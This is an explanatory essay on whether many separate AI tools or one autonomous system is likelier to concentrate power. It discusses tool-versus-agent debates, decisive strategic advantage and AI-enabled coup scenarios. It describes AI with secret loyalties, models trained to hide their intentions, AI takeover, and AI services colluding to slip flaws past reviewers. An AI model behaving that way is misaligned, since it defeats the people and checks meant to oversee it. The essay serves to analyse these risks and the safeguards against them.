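# Many AI tools or one autonomous system: how each can concentrate control, and which safeguards matter

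## Tools, agents and control: the terms of the comparison

An organisation can buy many separate artificial intelligence (AI) products that each do one kind of task for its staff, or it can hand a wide range of work to one general system that plans and acts by itself. Researchers have argued since at least 2012 over which form is safer, and much of that argument concerned accidents in which a very capable system might pursue an aim that nobody intended. A related question is whether one form is more likely than the other to concentrate power, since either might leave a few people, or the AI itself, in control of things everyone else depends on.

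A hospital might use twenty AI products. One marks suspicious shadows on chest X-rays, another drafts discharge letters, and another forecasts how many beds the wards will need next week. A radiologist reads the marked scan, a doctor signs the letter, and a manager decides whether to open another ward. Another hospital might hand all this work to one system, which admits patients, assigns beds, orders drugs, books operations and writes the staff rota, while the managers read a summary in the evening.

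The twenty-product hospital uses tool AI, meaning AI that does bounded tasks at a person's request and leaves the important decisions to people. The same arrangement across a country's clinics, banks and schools would be distributed tools, meaning many AI products and services, each with a limited task, spread over many users and organisations. The one-system hospital relies on a single autonomous system, one general AI (possibly running as many copies) that pursues goals across many domains on its own. Such a system is a very broad kind of AI agent. An AI agent plans, acts, observes the result and repeats, with little or no human approval between steps. Most agents have far smaller jobs than running a hospital; one might only reorder surgical gloves when stocks fall.

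Products that look separate may share a base model, the large trained model on which companies build many different products. The letter-drafting product and the bed forecaster can come from different firms, under different brands, and still send their requests to the same model. Products can also take instructions from an orchestrator, an AI system that splits a job into parts and directs other AI systems to do them. A manager at the twenty-product hospital could type "free ten beds by Friday", and the orchestrator would have one product find patients fit to leave, another draft their letters and another book their transport. ServiceNow, a business software company, has an orchestrator that coordinates specialised agents across a company's departments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives it as an example of "singular governance", in which one organisation controls every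 agent in the system. An orchestrator might well assign jobs to people too, such as a hospital porter. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists AI delegating to a human alongside humans delegating to AI and AI delegating to AI.

A controller is a person or body that can direct, change, cut off or stop an AI system. The hospital's board is a controller because it can cancel a contract. The firm that sells the letter-drafting product is also a controller, as is the developer of the base model, which can alter or withdraw the model. A nurse who asks the product for a shorter letter has much less control. She can ignore what it produces, but she cannot change the product or stop it for anyone else.

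### Where the contrast came from

The contrast between tools and agents entered the debate on AI risk in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity concerned with the dangers of very capable AI. The institute expected a future AI to maximise a "utility function", a mathematical statement of what the system should value, and wanted to find a function that would keep people safe. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster under that plan above 90 per cent, even if a hundred leading experts had checked the design. He preferred tools such as Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to a driver, who can take it, change the settings or ignore it.

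Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that work in two steps. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including A's likely effects and the alternatives, whereas an agent executes A. Programmers who can separate the two steps can build either kind, and Karnofsky thought that most or all modern software allowed this. He concluded that even a very general AI would probably work as a tool by default.

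Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute disagreed. He had already argued against earlier proposals for machines that only answer questions, saying that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, including what to learn, how to interpret it, and which of countless possible answers to give. His *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* reclassified Karnofsky's tools as "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". The two men differ on whether a search powerful enough to find excellent plans can remain free of aims of its own.

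Another objection Karnofsky discussed, more directly relevant to control, is that people might build agents anyway to gain power quickly and outrun their rivals. He replied that the remedy would then be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents, because a programmer in that much of a hurry would not stop to apply a theory of safe goals either.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the pair to four types in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines an oracle as a system that only answers questions, a genie as one that carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and a sovereign as one that acts autonomously in the world, possibly with long-range objectives. A tool has no goals to pursue and is more like a flexible and capable version of ordinary software. Katja Grace's summary of the chapter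 for a reading group, *Superintelligence 15*, gives Bostrom's reasons for doubting that the types can be ranked by safety, with the sovereign last. Each type could more or less emulate the others, so they do not differ in what they can ultimately do. An oracle that works exactly as its makers intended can still serve a bad purpose, and a machine that waits for one person's orders is only as safe as that person.

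Grace placed Bostrom's types along two axes: how far the AI acts on a set of preferences, and how much ongoing say people have in what it does. Neither axis measures how many people have that say, so a genie that obeys one minister would sit at the same point as one that obeys a parliament. The axes also leave out the number of machines, which Eric Drexler took up in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute that treated advanced AI as a collection of services.

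### How autonomous, how many systems, how many controllers

A system's autonomy can change while everything else about it stays the same. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) grades systems from a Level 1 "copilot", which assists a human operator, to a Level 3 agent, which plans and executes with little or no human intervention. Both may run on the same underlying model and differ only in whether a person approves an action before it happens. A hospital manager who approves each week's rota is using a tool. If she ticks a box marked "apply automatically", she has an agent, although the software, the supplier and the people able to switch it off are the same. Karnofsky was right that the two steps can be separated. But if only a single setting separates them, calling a product a tool describes how someone is using it now and gives little assurance about how it will be used later.

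Counting AI systems is difficult. The survey separates single-agent designs from designs in which a planner, several executors and a critic share the work. Once an orchestrator directs the hospital's twenty products, they could be counted as twenty systems or as one. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the general question of when to treat a collection of interacting AI systems as a single composite system. No settled rule exists, so anyone who claims that a country relies on "many" AI systems needs to say what makes them separate.

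Controllers are similarly difficult to count, because only independent ones qualify. Two officials who take orders from the same minister count as one controller. How controllers share authority also matters. Requiring five partners to agree before redirecting a system spreads control, but letting any of them redirect it alone creates five opportunities for misuse. Markets spread control too, because customers who distrust one supplier can switch to another. Combining one or many systems with one or many controllers gives four arrangements.

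| | One controller | Many independent controllers |
|---|---|---|
| **One system** | A single company's system: one firm owns and directs the AI that runs every hospital in a region | A jointly governed project: several governments share one AI, and no member can redirect it alone |
| **Many systems** | One firm's fleet of products: the hospital's twenty products all come from a supplier that can change or withdraw them | A market of independent suppliers: the twenty products come from firms with no common owner, base model or data centre |

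*ARCHES* has a similar fourfold scheme, from "single/single" to "multi/multi" delegation. It counts the people or institutions that hand work to AI. Counting controllers classifies some important cases differently. A hundred hospitals that buy all their AI products from one firm count as multi/multi delegation, but they belong in the bottom-left cell of the table because that firm can alter all of those products.

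Any of the four cells can hold tools or agents. People who compare "many tools" with "one autonomous system" tend to picture a market of modest products and a single company's highly autonomous AI. These two cases differ in autonomy, the number of systems and the number of controllers. If the market turns out to be safer, the comparison cannot show which difference made it safer, and a government that acted on the result might break up systems when it should have added controllers.

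In late 2026, companies deploy a mix of these forms. OpenAI announced on 31 July that its models reached more than one billion people and two million businesses (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses*). Personal agents, which browse the web, send email and buy things on a user's behalf, are newer. Meta released one called Muse on 8 September. Within six weeks, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, and a quarter of them use it daily, Meta said on its earnings call (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). OpenAI's competing agents, Dots, launched that month, all running on one model but each with its own cloud computer (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*). OpenAI has since begun to route tasks among several of its models, and in December it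 opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Agents have spread at work too. OpenAI's coding agent Codex and its ChatGPT Work, which carries out multi-step jobs across a person's apps and files, together passed 10 million weekly users in July by the company's own count (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates*). Orchestrators like ServiceNow's direct teams of agents inside firms. Only a few companies develop the leading models, largely because of the cost.

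Muse can be counted as having ten million controllers or one. Each user tells her own agent what to buy and can stop using it, but Meta operates all of the agents. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale, and Osmonbekov points out that delegated shopping would give the company more influence over which sellers people find. When the question is who shapes that market, Muse belongs with the fleets run by a single firm.

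### What counts as extreme concentration

Concentration of control means that very few independent controllers can direct the AI a society depends on, regardless of how they use that ability. Writers who warn of extreme concentration of power mean a further and worse outcome.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs in the newsletter Governing Transformative AI, gives the fullest definition. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even against resistance. They call concentration extreme when three conditions hold together.

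1. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power. They might have sole use of the best models or of the chips that run them, or they might combine AI with an advantage they already hold, such as a state's security service.
2. The actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people, whether politically, economically, by force, or by controlling what people know and believe.
3. The disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

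Stead and Hobbs's first condition covers a developer that makes its AI widely available but still captures almost all of the economic benefit, so wide use does not prove that control is widely shared. The third condition distinguishes their definition from ordinary tyranny and monopoly. Heads of state have always needed generals and officials who might turn on them, and workers and soldiers could withhold their labour and service. AI that did those jobs would remove that leverage. Dependence alone might have a similar effect, once a society can no longer function without certain systems or the alternatives have disappeared.

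If the director of the one-system hospital used the system to sack her critics, she would have concentrated control over the hospital. But her patients could still go elsewhere, a court could reinstate the staff and a new board could dismiss her, so her control would fall far short of the definition.

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines its subject by the scope of the decisions a group controls. It describes a small number of people with the power to make "all of the important decisions about the future". Even a successful coup in the most powerful country would not meet this definition, because no single institution makes all such decisions today, but the profile treats a coup as a possible step towards it. By the profile's figures, no country now earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1 per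 cent.

Stead and Hobbs include permanence in their definition of extreme concentration, whereas 80,000 Hours treats it as a probable consequence. The difference affects what a safeguard has to achieve. Under Stead and Hobbs's definition, a measure that keeps a seizure of power reversible, such as a working alternative to the dominant AI, prevents the extreme outcome even if the seizure succeeds. Neither definition implies that the outcome is likely, and the 80,000 Hours profile lists forces that work against it, including commercial competition that keeps giving ordinary customers better models.

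### Control by people and control by an AI

Power might also pass to the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates autonomous misalignment, in which a system's own strategic behaviour escapes inadequate containment, from harmful human use, which may begin with a system that works exactly as intended. A rough way to tell the results apart is to count the people who can still redirect or stop the AI. Too few people can if a small group has taken control, and nobody can if the AI has, even if someone owns it under contract.

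Handing work to AI does not by itself cause that. Sienicki and Sienicki use "permanent human disempowerment" only for a lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, with no realistic way to regain it, and they note that people could lose this influence and still be alive and prosperous. People who delegate may keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Those three conditions are a more useful test than the size or autonomy of any one system, and the twenty-product hospital can fail it too. If nobody on the staff can still plan the wards without the bed forecaster, and no other supplier sells one, the board's right to cancel the contract gives it very little control.

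Many cases will involve both kinds of control. 80,000 Hours limits its profile to power held by humans but concedes that no clean distinction exists. Its invented scenario for the 2030s shows why. AI systems draft most of a governing council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter what members read, while quietly serving the executives of the companies that built them. The other council members would have seen the same proposals if the systems had been serving an aim of their own.

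## How one autonomous system could concentrate control

Writers who fear that one AI system could end up in control of everything usually describe four steps. A developer gets ahead of its rivals. It uses its AI to improve AI, which speeds up progress. Its lead grows until no rival can catch up. Then the AI, or whoever commands it, uses that lead to take control of institutions outside the company, such as a government or its armed forces.

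### From a small lead to a large one

Leads in AI are common and mostly harmless. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first for about a year after its release in March 2023 on the group's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI had a better chatbot than anyone else that year, but this did not bring it close to controlling a country. A lead would matter much more if AI did most of the work of improving AI.

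Improving a model means proposing changes to its design or training, writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. AI already does part of this work. If it did nearly all of the work, each new model would speed up the development of its successor. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, estimates that by 2030 a leading company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of an AI that surpasses human experts, all working day and night. The estimate assumes that each copy would use computing power as efficiently as a human brain.

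The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) also points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* that a gap of a few months between two companies becomes a much larger gap in capability when progress speeds up. She gives no figures, so the growth rates here are invented for illustration. If capability doubles every T months and the leader is L months ahead, the leader's AI is 2^(L/T) times as capable as the follower's. A three-month lead therefore makes the leader's AI about 1.2 times as capable (2^(3/12)) if capability doubles once a year, and 8 times as capable (2^3) if it doubles every month.

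| Capability doubles every | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

The gap between two companies could widen quickly. Suppose an AI's capability doubles once a year until it reaches a certain level, and every month after that. If the leader's AI reaches that level on 1 January and the follower's on 1 April, the leader's is 1.2 times as capable on 1 January, about 2.2 times by 1 February, 4.2 times by 1 March and 8 times by 1 April. From then on both double monthly, so the leader's AI stays 8 times as capable.

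This assumes that the follower makes the same progress as the leader, three months later. A follower that copied the leader's methods sooner would keep the ratio lower, and if the leader hit a limit, the follower would catch up three months later. The arithmetic also requires a measure on which one AI can be twice as capable as another, such as the amount of research an AI finishes in a day. The Epoch index is not such a measure, because a score of 170 doesn't mean a model is twice as capable as one that scores 85.

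Katja Grace added another qualification in the online discussion of her reading-group post *Superintelligence 7* (2014), on Bostrom's chapter about this subject. Until an AI project produces most of its own improvement, most of that improvement comes from the rest of the world, which is presumably improving about as fast as the project. So a project could gain a runaway lead only after that point. Cotra places the danger at a similar point. She sees a good chance that a company a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers would soon have AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's, though she thinks this depends heavily on how fast AI improves from there.

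The leader could also extend its lead. Forethought mentions buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging their projects. If a government merged its country's AI companies into one national project to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states, that project might gain a lead of many years. A company can also widen the gap by withholding its best hacking or weapons-design models for safety reasons, which leaves everyone else with weaker ones.

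### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a lead a decisive strategic advantage if it brings technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". A company whose AI is eight times as capable as its nearest rival's does not meet this very high bar if an army can still shut the company's data centres. An AI could also do terrible damage without meeting it, for instance in a war that destroyed the AI as well.

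The holder of such an advantage might form a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A company or state with a decisive lead in AI could create a singleton by using its superior technology to stop others from catching up.

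Forming a singleton does not by itself concentrate control in a few hands. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic and a moral code that people everywhere enforce on one another. A world republic could have many independent controllers.

Bostrom thought a good singleton could have advantages, such as ending arms races that independent states may be unable to end themselves. He also thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. But he worried that a bad one would have nothing outside it to correct it. When a government ruins its country today, rivals overtake it, some of its people emigrate, and those who stay can see that other countries are better run. Other states may even invade. A singleton would face none of these pressures, and surveillance might let it suppress every challenge from within. A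 decisive lead could therefore produce the entrenchment that Stead and Hobbs require before they call a concentration of power extreme.

Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and participants in Grace's discussion disagreed about whether that was a decisive advantage. One thought the country could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and replenishing its stock before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, a small group within it would have struggled to do so. Such a group would have needed many officers and pilots to cooperate.

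American leaders did not try, and Bostrom doubts that an AI would be as restrained. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports his argument that many of the factors that stop people from exploiting a decisive advantage do not apply to AI systems. For example, most people would refuse to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI with a different attitude to risk might accept.

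### Control by the AI or through it

A decisive lead could leave either the AI or a small group it obeys in control. The AI would keep control if its developers had failed to align it, that is, to give it the aims they intended. A small group would gain control if the developers had succeeded and had intended the AI to obey that group. Better alignment methods would therefore make an AI takeover less likely, but they would also give a would-be dictator a more reliable tool.

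Forethought similarly concludes that AI could enable a coup whether or not developers solve alignment. A coup could also lead to an AI takeover. A leader might seize power using AI that only appeared loyal, then lose that power to the AI.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI systems that would surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, hacking and other skills useful for seizing power. In April 2025, they judged that existing AI was far from this level. They identify three factors that would make a coup using such systems more likely.

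An institution's AI could be loyal to its leaders alone. An army under pressure to keep up with a rival might buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. The robots could then carry out an illegal order from the head of state that human soldiers might have refused. This is hard to prevent because leaders have legitimate authority, and a machine that questioned every order would be of little use. War and other emergencies would also leave less time to examine what the army was buying.

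AI could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the most likely beneficiary. Researchers have already trained models to hide their intentions, although in 2025 the deception was basic and easy to discover. Detection methods will improve too, but outside auditors may still miss a hidden loyalty if their AI is much weaker than that of the company they are checking.

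A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Unlike the two kinds of loyalty, this would be dangerous even if no government or army used advanced AI. A chief executive might demand a version without safety limits, arguing that it made her more productive, while her staff used a restricted one and the public waited months for something weaker. If AI replaced the research staff, only the most senior people might know how capable the best model was.

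Exclusive access to advanced AI and AI loyalty to one person can reinforce each other. A head of state with sole use of the best AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army. An AI secretly loyal to one person could do its best work for that person and deliberately worse work for everyone else, which would give that person exclusive access to its full abilities.

Forethought illustrates the combination with a story set in 2030, in which the AI never pursues an aim of its own. The US government merges AI development into one project under Dr Nathan Reeves, who replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He alone can consult his AI adviser, and on its suggestion he has future systems made secretly loyal to him. The armed forces then adopt drones, tanks and communication networks with the same loyalty. No outside body has AI good enough to detect it. When the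 president tries to escalate a conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House.

### How close the leading developers are

No developer has a lead of that kind among public models in late 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer model had joined it at the top by 17 November. Google is not far behind. *The Epoch Brief* for 23 October put its Gemini 4 Argon at 166, the closest Google had come to the leaders since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

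Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points in a comparison by Epoch AI that began in January 2026. At that rate, the 5-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra amounts to roughly two or three months. Anthropic's sole lead lasted about a week. In Epoch AI's data, which run to the middle of 2026, GPT-4 held the longest lead, at a year, and OpenAI's o1 held the next longest, at a little over three months. The three-month lead in the worked example is therefore close to the longest that any company had held in public since GPT-4.

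A model can also lead the overall index while trailing in a particular skill. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics when it first took the top spot, but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A company that wants AI to speed up AI research presumably needs coding skill more than mathematical skill.

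The index is much less informative about models that companies have not released. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and Forethought pointed out in 2025 that no rule required them to disclose what those models could do. Even in public models, the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If one company pulled far ahead, outsiders might learn of it late.

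The closeness of today's race is also weak evidence against Cotra's argument, which requires only a small lead and a sharp acceleration. Evidence about acceleration is more relevant. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years of its data as over the previous two, with the change occurring in April 2024. Reasoning models arrived at roughly the same time, so the speedup may not be due to AI improving AI. Fable 5.2 scored above even the faster trend, though Bogaart and colleagues treat this result as a single data point.

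A company could let AI run its research only if the AI could do the work unsupervised. Hong gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One research group's tasks are a small sample, and probably a poor guide to how well the same models improve training code, where an experiment soon shows whether a change worked.

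### Chips, factories and governments

Software that improved every month would still need chips, and the supply of chips grows more slowly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If each advance in AI needs large experiments, a company's stock of chips would keep its progress well below a doubling every month. But better software also gets more out of the same chips, and researchers have not settled which effect would be larger.

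Turning a lead into military force takes more than chips. Forethought accepts that building an army today is slow, visible and dependent on many people, and that a government would notice a private army and shut it down long before it posed a threat. Forethought expects AI to change this by designing weapons quickly and making them in factories without human workers. It cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and perhaps less than $1 once production expands, but acknowledges that robots need significant further progress before they can do all human work. In its story of a company that overthrows the state, the chief executive first raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge industrial base. The government moves to break up the company only after this, when the company's robots can already make drones to use against officials.

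A government that acted sooner would have a much easier task. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in Grace's discussion that a firm that came to dominate the economy was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to succeed in seizing other people's. He reasoned that war needs heavy investment in personnel and equipment, and that AI looked better suited to production.

The same discussion considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That is a little over thirteen doublings, so even if productivity doubled every month, a government would have more than a year to notice and act. A company with a hundred times the budget would need only a hundredfold gain, which would take less than seven months at that rate.

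Another participant objected that overpowering the world's main armies might be enough to dominate it, even without outproducing it. Seizing one country takes less force. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Plotters can also find allies. Participants in Grace's discussion pointed out that disease and local rebels did much to help a few hundred Spaniards conquer the Aztec and Inca empires. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI might get similar help, perhaps by advising one side in a war between human factions. Christiano himself agreed that a very fast jump in capability could be decisive, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

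Timing also matters because Cotra expects police forces and armies to depend increasingly on AI to protect people from other AI. If one company's system became far better than the rest, she writes, we might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". A government in that position could still legally close the company, but doing so would switch off the government's own defences.

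Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The US government could therefore stop an American company far more easily than any other government could. It could also take the company over. A reader of Cotra's post thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering the state. In that reader's scenario, the executive branch would decide which aims the AI should have and who may use it. Nationalisation would remove the threat posed by the company's chief executive but give a few officials the same exclusive access.

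### Which steps need an autonomous system

A lead in capability doesn't require autonomy or a single system. GPT-4 was a year ahead of its rivals when people mostly used it to answer questions and draft text. Executives can lobby, buy up chips or withhold models to keep a lead, with or without AI.

Good AI tools make researchers faster, but the pace is still limited if a person has to approve every experiment. Capability could hardly double every month if people had to read all the results first. The argument that sharply accelerating research could concentrate control therefore depends on AI agents that can work without waiting for people. These agents need not be a single system, because a thousand different agents would have the same effect if they belonged to one company.

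How autonomous a system must be to turn an AI lead into control depends on the method. A head of state with sole access to the best AI could ask it for legal loopholes, campaign messages and a plan for weakening the courts, then have his party and officials carry out the advice. An AI that only answered questions would be enough for that. Breaking into thousands of military machines at once would probably require AI agents, because people could not work fast enough. Secretly building an army would certainly require them, because human workers might talk.

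An AI must be autonomous to take control for itself, but even an AI takeover does not require a single system. Cotra describes a case in which the AI systems that run the American and Chinese armed forces have different goals but cooperate to disempower both governments.

For a small group that wants power, exclusive access to AI matters more than the AI's form, which is why Cotra wants to require companies to sell any model they use internally. Suppose a developer replaced its one general system with twenty specialised tools that each waited for a person's approval before acting. Its research would probably slow down, and a secret army would be much harder to build. But if only its chief executive were allowed to use the tools, she would still have better legal, political and hacking advice than anyone who might try to stop her.

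## Why many separate AI tools might spread control

Twenty specialised tools would limit a chief executive's power if twenty independent organisations controlled them, because she would need their cooperation and any of them could refuse. The argument that separate tools spread control therefore holds only if the services a society depends on have independent controllers.

The engineer Eric Drexler makes the most detailed case for separate tools in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He calls his model comprehensive AI services. Together, the services can do any task people want done, including building new services, but no single system does everything. Drexler mainly argued that very capable AI doesn't have to be an agent with aims of its own. He wrote much less about who would own the services.

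### How services could add up to general ability

Drexler starts from how companies develop AI. Researchers find general methods, engineers apply them to a particular product, testers look for faults, and users' complaints shape the next version. AI is getting better at human tasks like these, so Drexler expects it to take over its own development one job at a time.

1. A developer automates one research job. By 2019, programs could already search for better designs for neural networks, although people still had to decide which kinds of design to search.
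2. Other jobs follow. One tool adjusts the training, another runs tests and another sorts users' complaints.
3. The tools begin to build new tools. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will miss appointments. One service asks the hospital what it needs, another suggests a design, another trains the model and another tests it.
4. Eventually these development services can meet almost any such request. Nobody needs a system that can already do everything, because the services can build whatever is missing.

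AI would then speed up AI research, perhaps enormously, without any system rewriting itself. The finished products could also be very capable but have narrow jobs. To translate well, a translation service might need more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any person has. But it receives a text, returns a translation and stops, and its knowledge gives it no reason to plan beyond that text.

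Drexler also thought companies would have little reason to build a general agent, and that building one would be harder than building services. Large language models have weakened that argument, because one model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler admits he had no idea in 2019 how strong and general these models might become.

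He still expects specialised models to prevail because they cost less. The computing needed to train a model grows roughly with its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) multiplied by the amount of training text. Developers usually increase the two together, so the computing needed grows with the square of the model's size. The computing needed for one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion each, since (500/50)² = 100, or 10,000 models with 5 billion each.

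These figures leave out labour costs. Someone has to choose the training data for each specialised model and judge whether the model works, and most people with the expertise to do so are employed by hospitals, universities and engineering departments. Drexler thinks AI assistants are making it practical for these experts to build their own models. Cardiologists who built and ran a cardiology model would become controllers alongside the AI companies, though the supplier of any base model they rented would still have some control.

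### Why a collection of services need not act as one agent

People who discuss AI safety have often assumed that a group of very capable AI systems would behave like a single agent. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern seems to support them. If an agent's choices meet certain conditions of consistency, it acts as though it gives every outcome o a number u(o), called its utility, and picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

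EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

Here p(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Services that shared one such function would have something like a single aim, which they might pursue against everyone's wishes.

Drexler replies that the theorem requires very little of an agent. A system that never acts meets the conditions, and so does one that acts only once, because it has no chance to contradict itself. A highly intelligent system can also have a utility function that covers only its current task, such as translating one text accurately.

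A group of agents can be inconsistent even if each agent is consistent, as an old puzzle from voting theory shows. Suppose three services review three plans for an electricity grid, with routes along the coast, over the hills or through the valley. The first service ranks them coast, hills, valley. The second ranks them hills, valley, coast, and the third ranks them valley, coast, hills. Two of the three prefer the coast to the hills, two prefer the hills to the valley, and two prefer the valley to the coast. No utility function can produce these majority choices, because it would have to score the coast above the hills, the hills above the valley, and the valley above the coast.

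Customers who doubt one service's answer can also take the question to a competitor, which they could not do if a single agent handled everything. Engineers on complex projects similarly ask for several proposals, send them to independent reviewers and hire a team to attack the design. Drexler argues that developers could supply such competitors and critics at any level of ability. By contrast, some researchers have argued that general agents with the same knowledge, aims and way of making decisions would be effectively equivalent, so a second opinion from one of them would be worth little.

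The arguments above are about the AI's aims, not who controls it. Even if a company's AI services compete with and criticise one another, its chief executive can still overrule any of them.

### Designing a power grid

Drexler uses engineering design as an example of a job that seems to need a general agent, because the designer must understand what people want, make plans and persuade people that the plans are good. He divides the job into separate tasks: turning a conversation into a specification, generating candidate designs, simulating them and comparing the results. A power grid shows what happens when different bodies control these tasks.

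Suppose a country needs a new grid by 2040, and the energy minister gives the whole job to one agent. It forecasts demand, chooses routes for the lines, simulates storms and evaluates its own simulations. It also applies for land, orders transformers and hires contractors. The minister can stop the agent, but everything she knows about the alternatives comes from its reports. Landowners and suppliers can refuse to deal with it, but none of them sees the whole plan.

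The country could instead divide the work among services under different controllers.

| Stage | What the AI services do | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | Forecast demand and turn the ministry's request into a specification | A parliamentary committee can reject the specification |
| Proposing | Produce rival plans for three competing engineering firms | The grid company can turn down any plan |
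| Criticising | Search the plans for flaws on behalf of a consumer group and the local councils | The councils can refuse permission to build |
| Testing | Simulate storms, power station failures and cyberattacks for an independent laboratory | The laboratory can refuse to certify a plan |
| Approving | Compare the remaining plans on cost, reliability and risk | The regulator can reject all of them |
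| Building and running | Order parts, schedule crews and balance supply with demand | The grid operator can stop work, and the regulator can block changes to the plan |

Suppose the minister wants a hidden switch that lets her office cut power to any city that votes against her. An agent that obeys her would add one. With separate services, she must either put the switch in a specification that a parliamentary committee reads or find an engineering firm willing to hide it. The laboratory would have a good chance of finding it, because a remote switch is an obvious target for the cyberattacks it simulates. She would need to win over or replace people in several bodies, any of whom could tell a newspaper.

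The consumer group has less power than the other bodies in the table because it can publish criticism but cannot stop anything unless the law requires the regulator to respond. Even the stronger bodies offer little protection if they lack independence. If the minister appoints the regulator, owns the laboratory and can dismiss the grid company's board, she can overrule most of the refusals in the table, which would leave the same number of AI services under far fewer controllers.

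Requiring several approvals gives much more protection when the approvers' mistakes are independent. Suppose five bodies must approve a plan, and each has a one-in-five chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss the flaw in about one in 3,000 flawed plans (0.2⁵). If they all rely on the same checking service and share its blind spot, they will miss it in one in five.

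More checks also block more good plans. If each of five bodies independently rejects one good plan in ten, all five approve a good plan only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). A country that urgently needs electricity might reasonably prefer fewer checks.

Drexler thinks organisations can usually leave strategic decisions to people. Strategic plans take a long time to carry out, so the quality of a decision matters more than its speed, and an AI that could make an excellent decision could suggest excellent options instead. He accepts that faster tasks, such as launching defensive missiles or trading shares, favour automatic control. In a power grid, software must rebalance supply within seconds when a power station fails, but people have time to choose the route of a new line. Companies may still feel pressure to hand over more decisions to AI than they need to.

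### Whether the services could collude

These checks would fail if the AI services colluded, for example if a design service hid a flaw and the services reviewing the design did not report it. Some writers on AI safety concluded that checks among several untrustworthy systems would fail for this reason, but Drexler thinks such collusion would be fragile.

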